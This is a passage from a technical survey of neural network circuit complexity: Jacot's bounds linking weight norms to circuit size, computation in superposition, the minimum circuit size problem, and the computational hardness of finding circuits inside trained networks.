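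The estimate is useless for small networks. It allows f about 3,900 connections at ε = 0.1, but f has only seven non-zero weights and biases.

Step 2 is also not rigorous. Making a weight 100 times as large is not a small change, and it can switch neurons on or off in later layers. To control these effects, Jacot replaces typical sensitivities with worst-case ones. If layer ℓ adds W_ℓ·ReLU(V_ℓ h) to its input h, the rigorous measure is

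R^(2/3) = min Σ_ℓ ‖D_ℓ |W_ℓ| |V_ℓ| A_(ℓ−1)‖₁^(2/3) + two similar terms for the input and output matrices.

The single bars replace each entry with its absolute value, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the entries. The diagonal matrix A_(ℓ−1) holds the largest absolute value that each input to the layer can reach. The diagonal matrix D_ℓ accounts for how strongly the remaining layers can magnify a change in each of the layer's outputs. The minimum is over all valid choices of D_ℓ. Each route through a neuron contributes the size of the largest signal it can carry, multiplied by the greatest effect that signal can have on the network's output.

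R_lin is at most 2R, but R can be much larger than R_lin. A small measured R_lin is therefore evidence that pruning will work, but it doesn't prove that a small circuit exists. A small R does prove this, but R requires worst-case sensitivities, which are much harder to compute.

### The two-sided bound

Jacot's main theorem connects circuit size with R in both directions. Let N_ω(f) be the smallest number such that, for every ε, some residual network approximates f within ε and has R at most N_ω(f)^ω·ε^(1−ω). Let H_α(f) be the smallest H for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ H·‖x − y‖^α for all x and y, a standard measure of smoothness. For ω > 1 and any small δ > 0,

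M_(2ω+δ)(f) + H_(1/ω)(f) ≲ N_ω(f) ≲ M*_(ω−δ)(f) + H_(1/(ω−δ))(f),

where ≲ leaves out constants that depend on ω, δ and the numbers of inputs and outputs. M* is a stricter version of M that I explain below.

If networks with small R approximate a function, then the function is smooth and fairly small circuits approximate it. Conversely, if small circuits approximate a smooth function, then networks with small R do too.

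The two directions don't match exactly. Minimising R guarantees a circuit of at most about the square of the optimal size, ignoring constants and logarithms. For example, take ω = 3 and ε = 0.1, and suppose the best circuit has ε^(−3) = 1,000 gates. To turn circuits into a network, Jacot replaces AND with a minimum, OR with a maximum and NOT with a change of sign, which makes R proportional to the number of gates. The most accurate circuit only supplies a correction of size ε, so it adds about 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to R. Pruning the network back into a circuit then gives R²/ε² = 1,000,000 gates.

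The theorem also requires smoothness. For 0 ≤ x < 1, the function that returns 1 if x is at least ½ and 0 otherwise needs no gates, because its value is the first binary digit of x. But the function jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½, and ReLU networks are continuous, so none can approximate it with an error below ½ everywhere.

M* is stricter than M in two ways. It uses the largest error on any input instead of the root mean square, and it gives deeper circuits a higher count. A circuit with n₁, n₂, … gates in its layers counts as (Σ n_ℓ^(2/3))^(3/2), so 10,000 gates count as 10,000 in a single layer but as 100,000 in 100 layers of 100. Jacot suspects that both restrictions come from the method of proof.

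The squaring may have a more fundamental cause, since R requires every intermediate step to be smooth, while a circuit's steps can be arbitrarily irregular. The gap is smaller for compositions of smooth functions. If the hardest step has 12 inputs and two derivatives, the best possible rate is 12/2 = 6 and the guaranteed rate is (12 + 3)/2 = 7.5, whereas squaring would give 12.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a tighter result for a different measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length K in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. For transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store weights with a fixed number of digits, the smallest possible weight norm, in suitable units, approaches K/log₂K as K grows. The logarithm appears because each non-zero weight carries information in its position as well as its value.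 For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest non-zero size, but convergence is slow, and Musat's construction would use about 375,000. K also does not measure running time, so a function computed by a short program that loops for a million steps has a small K but may need an enormous circuit.

### How errors grow under composition

When we feed one circuit's output into another, their gate counts and errors add up, and later steps can magnify the errors of earlier ones. Suppose three steps each have an error of 0.01 and can double any change in their input. By the final output, the first step's error can grow to 0.04 and the second's to 0.02, while the third's stays at 0.01, for a total of up to 0.07. For L steps that each have an error of at most ε and can magnify changes by a factor K of at least 1, *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally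 Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives the bound L·K^(L−1)·ε on the total error. With 20 steps and K = 2, the bound is about ten million times ε.

The number of extra gates needed to compensate for this depends on the rate. If the number of gates grows with the number of digits, as it does for f, a ten-million-fold gain in accuracy takes only about 23 more binary digits per step. With a rate γ, the number of gates can grow by a factor of ten million to the power γ.

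Composition is expensive at high rates even if later steps magnify nothing. To keep the total error at ε, two equally hard steps must each have an error of ε/2. For γ = 4, each circuit may then need 16 times as many gates, so the pair can need 32 times as many as one step alone. Jacot's general bound is

M_γ(f_L ∘ … ∘ f₁)^p ≤ constant · Σ (K_ℓ·M_γ(f_ℓ))^p, with p = γ/(γ + 1),

where K_ℓ is the largest factor by which the steps after step ℓ can magnify a change. As γ grows, p approaches 1 and the right-hand side approaches a plain sum. This sounds like good news for high rates, but M_γ has to be raised to the power γ to give a number of gates.

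The network measure behaves similarly. For ω = 1, composing two functions that each have a value of 10 gives a value of at most 28 if the outer function does not magnify changes, and at most 134 if it can magnify them tenfold. Jacot's bound has an additional factor of 2, which a small change to the architecture could remove. Neither measure fully satisfies the desired property that a composition's value is at most the sum of its parts' values. Jacot's earlier paper, *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, presents a measure that does, but it describes a function's regularity, not its circuit size.

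### From circuit size to the amount of data

A function with a small circuit should need less data to learn, because there are fewer small circuits to choose from. By Shannon's counting method, at most (3T²)^T circuits have T gates. So with N training examples, it is very likely that none of these circuits has a root-mean-square error on new data more than about √(T·log T/N) above its error on the training data.

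A function with rate γ has an approximating circuit of about ε^(−γ) gates. Leaving out logarithms and constants, its extra error on new data is at most about

ε + √(ε^(−γ)/N).

A smaller ε reduces the first term but allows more circuits, which increases the second. The terms are equal when ε = N^(−1/(2+γ)), so a function that fits the training data has a mean squared error of order N^(−2/(2+γ)) on new data. Halving this bound takes four times as much data for γ = 2 and 1,024 times as much for γ = 18. If we know only that a function of 1,000 inputs is smooth to first order, the corresponding bound is of order N^(−2/1,002), and halving it takes 2^501 times as much data.

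The two-sided theorem allows R to replace the circuit size, which gives a bound for trained networks of any size. Jacot notes that bounds of this kind tend to be very loose in practice.

Jacot also uses the formula to estimate γ for language models, whose error falls with the amount of data N roughly as N^(−0.095), and gets γ ≈ 18. Solving 2/(2 + γ) = 0.095 gives γ ≈ 19.05, while 18 corresponds to an exponent of exactly 0.1. A larger problem is that the 0.095 exponent comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which measured cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting text, not squared error. If the loss scales like the error itself instead of its square, the equation becomes 1/(2 + γ) = 0.095 and γ is only about 8.5.

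Small differences in the exponent also change the rate substantially. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports exponents from 0.06 to 0.09 for older language models, which correspond to rates from 31 to 20. All these values are well above 2, so any of them would put language models in the convex regime. But the formula is an upper bound on error, so reading γ from it assumes that the bound is tight and that training finds nearly the best function.

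The exponent may reflect the statistics of the training text rather than circuit size. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts it from how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. The formula has no free parameters and closely matched the results of training GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on two text datasets.

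### Compositional sparsity

Another line of work starts from the function's structure instead of the network's weights. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) defines a function of d inputs as compositionally sparse if it is composed of simpler functions that each depend on at most a fixed number of variables, and the number of these functions grows no faster than some power of d. The product of eight numbers qualifies, because seven two-input multiplications compute it.

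They prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A function is efficiently computable if a program can compute it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the input length. The proof unrolls this program into a circuit, with a layer of gates for each step. Each gate reads only a few bits, so the gates are the simple functions that the definition of compositional sparsity requires. For real-valued functions, Poggio applies the same argument to inputs and outputs with a fixed number of digits, then replaces every gate with a small neural network.

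Sparsity can make a network much smaller. *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) compares a network that follows how a function is built from simple functions with one that ignores this structure. If each simple function has k inputs and s derivatives, the first network needs on the order of ε^(−k/s) parameters for each simple function. The second needs on the order of ε^(−n/s) parameters, where n is the total number of inputs. If n = 1,000, k = 3, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first needs about 1,000 parameters for each simple function, and the second needs about 10^1,000 in total. By the same reasoning, we would expect a rate of 19 if the hardest step had 19 inputs and one derivative.

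Poggio's approach and Jacot's can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because they can describe different functions. An efficiently computable function in Poggio's sense needs a number of gates that grows like a power of log(1/ε), so its rate γ can be as close to zero as we like, whereas Jacot's theory is about rates above 2. A trained network has a fixed number of weights, so computing its output more precisely only takes more digits, as with the 13k − 5 gates for f. The function it was trained to imitate may need a larger network for each gain in accuracy. A high γ therefore describes the target function, or a series of growing networks. For a single trained network, the useful measures are R and an upper bound on C(f, ε) at a stated ε.

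Every function that a computer can evaluate in reasonable time is compositionally sparse, so compositional sparsity can't explain why neural networks learn some of these functions easily and others not at all.

Poggio's 2026 article claims that the feed-forward networks in transformers must be close to sparse, with the number of important weights per neuron staying bounded as the model gets wider. This prediction is testable, because developers should then be able to prune most of the weights with little loss. It goes further than the theorem, which guarantees only that some sparse network computes the function, since a trained network could compute the same function with dense weights.

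### Whether training finds the small circuit

Jacot's theorem relates two ways of measuring a function, but it does not show that gradient descent, the usual training method, minimises either. Training usually reduces the loss, often with weight decay, and its objective does not include R or R_lin. Musat's theorem has the same limitation because it concerns only the best possible weights, not how training reaches them.

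R_lin leads to a convex measure on functions, but R_lin itself is not convex in the weights, which are what training changes. Jacot shows that, up to constants and under similar smoothness conditions, minimising circuit size amounts to choosing a weighted sum of building blocks from an infinite list, with a penalty on the total weight. Each block is a circuit on a grid, with straight-line interpolation between the grid points. This problem is convex, but the number of blocks grows exponentially with their size, so finding the right ones can still take a very long time.

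The gain would come from functions that split into parts. If finding a circuit of T gates takes 2^T steps, finding ten separate 20-gate parts takes about ten million steps, while finding all 200 gates at once takes about 10^60. Jacot expects gradient descent to have a similar advantage and reports promising preliminary work, but has not proved it.

There is strong evidence that having a small circuit does not guarantee that a function can be learned efficiently. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every function with a small circuit from examples alone. For example, computing the parity of 1,000 bits takes only 3,996 gates, but finding such a circuit can be hard. Bayesian learning weighs all possible networks by how well they fit the data. According to *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, an online post with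 a discussion between researchers, it could learn parity from a modest number of examples. Gradient descent could not learn it if the parity is over an unknown subset of the bits.

Training the network on intermediate results can change this. For four bits, one can train it to output the parities of the first pair and the second pair as well as the parity of all four. The same discussion reports that this worked in experiments on up to 16 bits. In the 16-bit case, early layers learned the parities of groups of four and eight bits, and later layers combined them. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that a written chain of thought helps language models in the same way, by splitting a hard function into easily learned steps. They leave open whether gradient descent can discover such steps without help. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as an open problem whether training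 minimises any precise notion of complexity and, if so, whether that is circuit size, program length, weight norm or something else.

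## Correct the count when features share neurons

A neuron count treats each neuron as one gate. This suits the XOR network f, whose second neuron computes only x AND y. But a neuron in a trained network often responds to several unrelated properties of the input, called features, and one feature, such as being written in French, may correspond to a pattern across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies small networks that store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping patterns, an arrangement called superposition. If gates can share neurons in the same way, a network may contain many more gates than neurons.

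### Storing features and computing with them

The smallest example stores two features, x and y, in the single number h = x − y. If each feature is either 0 or 1 and they are never both 1, ReLU(h) recovers x exactly and ReLU(−h) recovers y. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that for two features in one dimension, the share of variance that a ReLU readout misses approaches zero as the features become rarer. A linear readout always misses at least half of the variance.

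However, h is 0 both when neither feature is active and when both are, so no later layer can compute x AND y from h. The two features are rarely active together, so that case matters little for storage, but it is the only case in which x AND y is 1.

A layer of d numbers can store a number of features that grows exponentially with d, as long as only a few are active at once. Each feature gets its own random direction. Reading one back also picks up interference from the others, of about √(s/d) if s features are active. For three active features and 1,000 numbers, the interference is about 0.05. A layer needs far more numbers to compute new features from the stored ones than to store them.

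### The AND of every pair

Suppose a layer has to provide the AND of every pair among 1,000 features, each 0 or 1. There are 499,500 pairs. The direct method gives each pair its own copy of f's second neuron, ReLU(x + y − 1), and so takes 499,500 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, share neurons between pairs instead:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1, by including each feature with probability p.
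2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. It then outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if there are none.
3. To read x AND y, average the outputs of all neurons connected to both x and y.

If x and y are both active, every neuron in the average outputs at least 1. If only one is active, a neuron outputs zero unless another feature in its subset is also active.

For example, take 20,000 neurons and p = 0.05, so that each pair shares 50 neurons on average. The average readouts are as follows.

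| Active features in the pair | 3 of 1,000 features active | 100 of 1,000 features active |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.05 | 5.90 |
| One | 0.10 | 4.95 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 4.01 |

Features can share neurons because few are active at once. With three active features, a cut-off at ½ works well because chance overlaps move the readout for a pair with one active feature by only about 0.04. With 100 active features, they move it by about 0.3, so no cut-off reliably separates readouts of 4.95 and 5.90.

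Hänni and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, that every readout is within ε of the correct value on every input with at most s active features. For a fixed s, on the order of log⁸m/ε² neurons are enough for m features. This grows very slowly with m but is already large at m = 1,000, where log⁸m is about 5.2 million with natural logarithms, ten times the number of neurons the direct method uses. The theorem describes very large m, and its neuron count may be far from the best possible at ordinary sizes.

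These counts assume that each feature arrives on its own wire. If the features arrive in superposition, the layer has to read them back first, which it can do without extra neurons by multiplying the readback matrix into its weights. But each feature it reads back has an error of about 1/√d. A neuron connected to a fraction of roughly 1/√d of the features adds up m/√d such errors. If they are independent, their sum is about

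√(m/√d) · 1/√d = √(m/d^1.5),

which is small only if d is larger than m^(2/3). Hänni and colleagues accordingly state a width of about m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, although their theorem for a single layer gives the smaller order √m. For 1,000 features, m^(2/3) is 100, or nearly 5,000 ANDs per neuron. The missing logarithms would raise the number of neurons considerably.

Hänni and colleagues show that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND of sparse inputs from a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights. The readout adds the activations of neurons where the two features have weights of the same sign and subtracts the activations of the rest. So the number of ANDs that one can read from a layer doesn't measure how many gates the network uses.

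### Deep circuits

A layer that provides ANDs can also provide any other two-input gate, because each gate is a weighted sum of x, y, x AND y and a constant. For example, XOR is x + y − 2(x AND y), as in f. If such layers were stacked directly, errors would grow, possibly exponentially with depth, so Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correction layer after each one.

The correction layer reads each feature and writes it to a random set of neurons with random signs. It then rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number. The function 3·ReLU(v − ⅓) − 3·ReLU(v − ⅔) does this for totals near 0 or 1, turning 0.2 into 0 and 0.9 into 1. Adding shifted copies of the function extends it to other whole numbers. Rounding fails if the interference exceeds ⅓ or if too many active features write to the same neuron.

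The resulting network emulates a circuit of width m, using width m^(2/3)·s², up to logarithms, and twice the circuit's depth. The emulation works on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that activate at most s gates in each layer. For fixed s, a network of width d therefore emulates a circuit of width about d^1.5, so 10,000 neurons per layer could emulate a million gates per layer. Shi and colleagues point out that the supporting argument is only a proof sketch.

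The factor s² can cancel the saving. With ten active gates, s² is 100, so the network for a million gates per layer would need about a million neurons per layer even before including the logarithmic factors. NOT gates are also a problem, because the negation of a rarely active feature is almost always active.

### A lower bound from counting parameters

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove limits on such savings. They consider one architecture whose parameters determine which ANDs it computes and in what order. Fix a list of m′ different pairs. There are m′! ways to assign them to the m′ outputs, and each gives a different function. Different functions need different parameters, so almost all of these orderings need at least

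log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂ m′

bits of parameters. It is Shannon's counting argument again, with parameter strings in place of circuits. For 499,500 outputs, log₂(m′!) is about 8.7 million bits.

At a fixed number of bits per parameter, the network needs on the order of m′ log m′ parameters. If it consists of a fixed number of n × n weight matrices, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′). A single matrix of 16-bit weights would need about 739 neurons for the 499,500 outputs. The n neurons in such a network can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although they can store exponentially many.

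The bound has the same order of growth even if the network may be wrong on a fraction δ of the test inputs, with δ below ½. Adler and Shavit count only orderings whose correct answers differ from each other on more than a fraction 2δ of these inputs. The network's answers are therefore closer to those for the intended ordering than to those for any other, as in an error-correcting code, and enough orderings remain to give the bound. The test set has one input for each listed pair, with only those two features active. If it instead included every possible pair, and only a small part of them were listed, a network that always returned zero would be right most of the time.

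Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach the bound, with about √m′·log m′ neurons per layer, a constant number of layers and no errors, if at most two features are active. They mostly assign a random set of neurons to each output and connect both of its inputs to that set, whereas Hänni and colleagues assign a random set to each input. Inputs that appear in more than m′^(1/4) outputs would create too many overlaps, so they are handled separately. The method extends to more active features, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with their number.

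### Why the two results do not conflict

A layer with 100 neurons can compute 499,500 ANDs without violating the lower bound, because the bound covers a different task. Hänni and colleagues compute one fixed collection, the ANDs of all pairs, which a one-line rule describes. Adler and Shavit's bound applies to an architecture that must be able to produce any ordering. They stress that it gives no bound for a particular function, which may have a much shorter description than most.

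The two papers also count different things. Hänni and colleagues do not count the readout matrix, which has about 50 million entries for 100 neurons and 499,500 outputs. Rearranging the rows of this matrix reorders the ANDs without changing any neurons. Adler and Shavit count every parameter, and their networks must compress the outputs back into n numbers. They acknowledge that an earlier version of the pairwise construction, which left its outputs uncompressed, uses fewer neurons than their bound would allow.

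When the outputs do have to be compressed for another layer, the construction by Hänni and colleagues has a width of about m′^(2/3), according to Adler and Shavit, where m′ is the number of outputs, not inputs. That is above √(m′ log m′) for large m′, as it should be. Shi and colleagues add that a difference between approximate and exact answers can't explain the gap, because a cut-off at ½ makes any answer with an error below ½ exact.

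A result from October 2026 shows how much the uncounted part can matter. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, store m features in one vector with random directions and give every pair its own threshold gate to read it. They calculate how long the vector must be for all the gates to be right with high probability. With the best common weights and bias, the length is about

s(3√(2 ln s) + √(2 ln(m − s)))².

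For three active features out of 1,000, this gives 200, and for ten it gives about 1,030, which is more than the number of features. The formula is for large s, so these values are only a rough guide. In either case there are still 499,500 gates, and only their input vector gets shorter.

### Packing whole networks into a larger one

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research extend the idea from single gates to whole networks. They ask how many small networks fit into one large network if only a few have to run on any given input. Each neuron in a small network is represented by many neurons in the large network, which also represent neurons from other small networks. Averaging over these copies recovers its value. The number of small networks that fit then grows in proportion to the large network's parameters rather than its neurons,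 up to logarithmic factors. Layers of 1,000 neurons would fit 250 small networks four neurons wide without sharing neurons, but on the order of (1,000/4)² = 62,500 in superposition.

Since 12 August 2025, the post has carried a notice that some of its mathematics was wrong, but that correcting it doesn't change the main conclusions much. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) explain in *Circuits in Superposition 2* that the original calculation of how errors spread through several layers was incorrect, and that errors would grow out of control in that design. In the corrected version, the leading error comes from active circuits' signals leaking into inactive circuits.

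A December 2025 test implemented a revised design with hand-coded weights. It packed 557 circuits, each four neurons wide, into layers of 1,000 neurons. If an on/off bit was 1, each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector five times by an angle specific to that circuit. Otherwise, it had to return zero. With one circuit active, all 557 did better than a constant guess for the first two rotations. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation.

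The main failure was that noise switched on circuits that should have stayed off. These produced more noise, which switched on others, and the errors grew much faster than the theory predicted. So even 557 circuits, little more than twice the number that fit side by side, were hard to run for more than a few layers. The asymptotic count of 62,500 is a poor guide at this size, although better error correction might narrow the gap.

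### What trained networks do

Hand-built constructions show what weights can compute, but training may find different solutions. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a ReLU layer with a linear readout to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 features, typically with 1,000 neurons and three features active at a time. Each feature had its own input, so only the neurons had to be shared.

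In the trained networks, every neuron received input from every feature, unlike in the theoretical design, where connections are sparse. Each neuron's weights took one of two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. For any two features x and y, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active features, their outputs are as follows.

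| x, y | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 for x, −0.25 for y | −0.25 for x, 0.1 for y | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by 4 gives exactly x AND y. Other active features add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group. Other combinations of the columns give other gates, such as XOR or OR, from the same neurons.

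Each AND is thus spread over the whole layer, and each neuron contributes to all 4,950 outputs. The networks kept this arrangement even when they had enough neurons to give each AND its own neuron. The arrangement broke down when the inputs were less sparse. With about ten or more active features, and especially with 100 neurons or fewer, some networks learned little more than a multiple of x + y.

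Newgas placed no limit on the readout, which had 10 million weights (with one output for each ordered pair, including unused pairs), compared with 100,000 in the layer itself. The dense solution may depend on this unrestricted readout. Shi and colleagues describe another experiment by Adler and others in which networks trained on sparse pairwise-AND formulas did learn to route inputs to sets of neurons that belong to particular outputs.

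It can be hard to tell whether a trained network computes in superposition. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and the network had a lower loss than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. But Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the task also rewarded a linear mixing of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing.

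In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed the loss. With squared errors, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. With fourth powers, which penalise large errors more heavily, it handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When they moved one feature's activity to another feature's neurons, the largest output moved to that other feature in every pair they tested. The outputs were about a fifth too small on average, so covering every feature reduced accuracy. The same 50 neurons can therefore compute 50 functions well or 100 less well, depending on the loss.

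### When to count parameters

Neurons are still the right unit for counting the nonlinear steps a network runs on an input, because sharing neurons between features does not change the number of steps. They are also the right unit when each neuron has one job or when most features can be active together. The XOR network f has only two features and must handle both being active at once, so its count stays at two.

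If a network's operations are sparse and may outnumber its neurons, parameters are the better unit for measuring how many separate operations it can hold. The count should be in bits and include any readout the task needs. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of 16-bit weights holds 16 million bits. By Adler and Shavit's argument, this can specify an arbitrary ordering of at most about 870,000 ANDs, whereas counting neurons would give 1,000. The rotation test fell far short of the corresponding upper limit for its own circuits.

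A count of operations in superposition should also state how many features are active at once and how much error is permitted, since changing either can remove the saving from sharing neurons. If the count relies on a linear readout recovering the operations, the same test on a random network of the same shape shows how many can be recovered without training the network. Showing that the network uses an operation requires changing the activations that represent it and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

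A neuron count is a reasonable starting point for tracing one behaviour through a language model, even if superposition lets the whole model hold more operations than neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description as features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few learned directions.

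## Search a trained network for a small circuit

The size of a circuit found for a behaviour in a trained network is an upper bound on the circuit size that behaviour needs. Proving a lower bound requires ruling out every smaller circuit. Even if training favours small circuits, as Jacot proposes, the weights contain no proof that a given circuit is the smallest. Lower bounds can be derived from the number of inputs or linear pieces, but they are usually crude.

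### The minimum circuit size problem

The minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is to decide, given the truth table of a Boolean function and a number s, whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function. An algorithm for MCSP would give both upper and lower bounds on the function's minimum circuit size. For XOR over AND, OR and NOT gates, the answer is no for s = 3 and yes for s = 4, so the minimum is four gates.

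Trying every circuit works only for very small cases. With 20 inputs and ten gates of three types, each gate has up to 3 × 30² = 2,700 possible settings, so there are about 2 × 10³⁴ circuits to try. The truth table has 1,048,576 entries.

MCSP is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. For MCSP, the proposed solution is a circuit, and the program checks it by running it on every row of the truth table. Whether MCSP is NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in NP, has been open since Leonid Levin's founding work on NP-completeness. In *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, Ilango proved a version of the NP-completeness claim in which circuits can consult a shared random function, and considers this the strongest evidence so far that MCSP is NP-complete.

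Whether MCSP is NP-hard seems to have remained an open question in 2026, a year in which AI systems settled many others. In June, Loff, Sherif and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* that theorists commonly conjecture MCSP to be NP-hard but can prove it only in restricted cases or under extra assumptions. None of the 40 groups of theoretical computer science results that *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists for October has MCSP in its title.

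The version for partial functions is closer to machine learning, because training data fix a function's value on only some inputs. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman recount in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* that Ilango proved this version hard in 2020 by assuming the exponential-time hypothesis. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes at least 2^(cn) time on n variables for some c > 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, so the 2020 proof relies on a false assumption. Its conclusion may still be true, and Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) had already proved the partial version NP-hard under randomised reductions, without the hypothesis.

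Estimating the minimum circuit size isn't much easier than finding it exactly. Allender and Hirahara studied estimates that may be off by a factor slightly less than the length of the truth table. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), no efficient algorithm can produce even these estimates, though the problem is not NP-complete either.

### Why strong lower bounds are hard to prove

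Lower bounds for specific functions improved in late 2026. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication also contains a lower bound of n times a power of log n for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all items in a list differ. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) formalises the step from the paper's setting to circuits of two-input gates, but notes that nobody has given a numerical value for the exponent. Without that value, the theorem can't be used to calculate a minimum number of gates for a list of, say, a thousand items.

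Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Anthropic's proof that the permanent, a relative of the determinant, needs algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply, larger than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. No one has proved a comparable bound for Boolean circuits that solve an NP problem such as Clique, which asks for a group of points in a graph that are all connected to each other. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that proving no efficient algorithm solves Clique would require showing that every possible set of neural network weights fails, along with every other efficient method.

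Razborov and Rudich found in the 1990s that the known proofs of circuit lower bounds shared a pattern, which they called a natural proof. Such a proof shows that a function is hard by finding a property of truth tables that meets three conditions listed by Loff and colleagues.

- **Usefulness.** The hard function has the property, and no function with a small circuit does.
- **Largeness.** A noticeable share of all functions have it.
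- **Constructiveness.** A program can test for it efficiently, given the whole truth table.

A property of this kind is also a test that tells functions with small circuits from random ones. But cryptographers believe that some functions with small circuits, called pseudorandom functions, have truth tables that no efficient test can distinguish from random. If they are right, no natural proof can show that a function needs more than polynomially many gates. The recent bounds just above n are far too small to conflict with this.

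The barrier also limits complexity measures. Franco's score, which measures how often flipping one input bit changes the output, is about 0.5 for random functions, but a score of 0.5 does not show that a function needs a large circuit. The parity of half the input bits needs only about 2n gates, and it scores exactly 0.5 because flipping a bit always changes the output if the bit is in that half and never does otherwise. Any score that is efficient to compute, low for every function with a small circuit, and high for a good share of all functions would break pseudorandom functions.

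Loff and colleagues proved, without cryptographic assumptions, a barrier to proving lower bounds for constant-depth circuits. It covers proofs whose test is a constant-depth circuit, which includes most known proofs in this area. At depth 20, no such proof can give a lower bound of 2^(n^(7/15)) gates. The best known lower bound at that depth is for parity and is far lower, with an exponent of order n^(1/19).

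### Searching inside a given network

Interpretability researchers usually look for a small part of an existing network that accounts for its behaviour, rather than the smallest possible circuit for a function. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines several versions of this search for ordinary feedforward networks and works out how hard each one is. A circuit here is a set of neurons. The search can be local, covering given inputs, or global, covering all possible inputs.

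| Query | What to find | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | At most u neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Ablation | At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping | At most u neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | At most k neurons whose activity, copied from another input, brings that input's output with it | NP-complete | NP-hard |
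| Necessary circuit | At most k neurons that include one from every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Gnostic neurons | Neurons active on one set of inputs and not on another | Efficient | Open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential | Efficient | Open |

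(A coNP-complete problem is the mirror image of an NP-complete one, with a quick check for "no" instead of "yes".)

Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient approximation for sufficient circuits, necessary circuits, ablation, clamping and patching. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get arbitrarily close to the smallest size given more time. Three kinds of probabilistic algorithm fail too, including those that are right on all but a few inputs. These results assume standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so there is no easy way to tell whether small ones are common enough for a search to find one by chance.

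Finding a sufficient circuit stays hard even when the network is shallow, with small weights and few inputs, the circuit sought is small, and only the number of neurons grows. This part of the result rests on the belief that finding k mutually connected points in a graph takes much longer as k grows. One of the main reasons for holding that belief was that it follows from the exponential-time hypothesis. That hypothesis has been refuted, though the belief could still be true.

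Checking robustness becomes feasible if the set of neurons to test is small. A set of 20 has about a million subsets, which a computer can check one by one.

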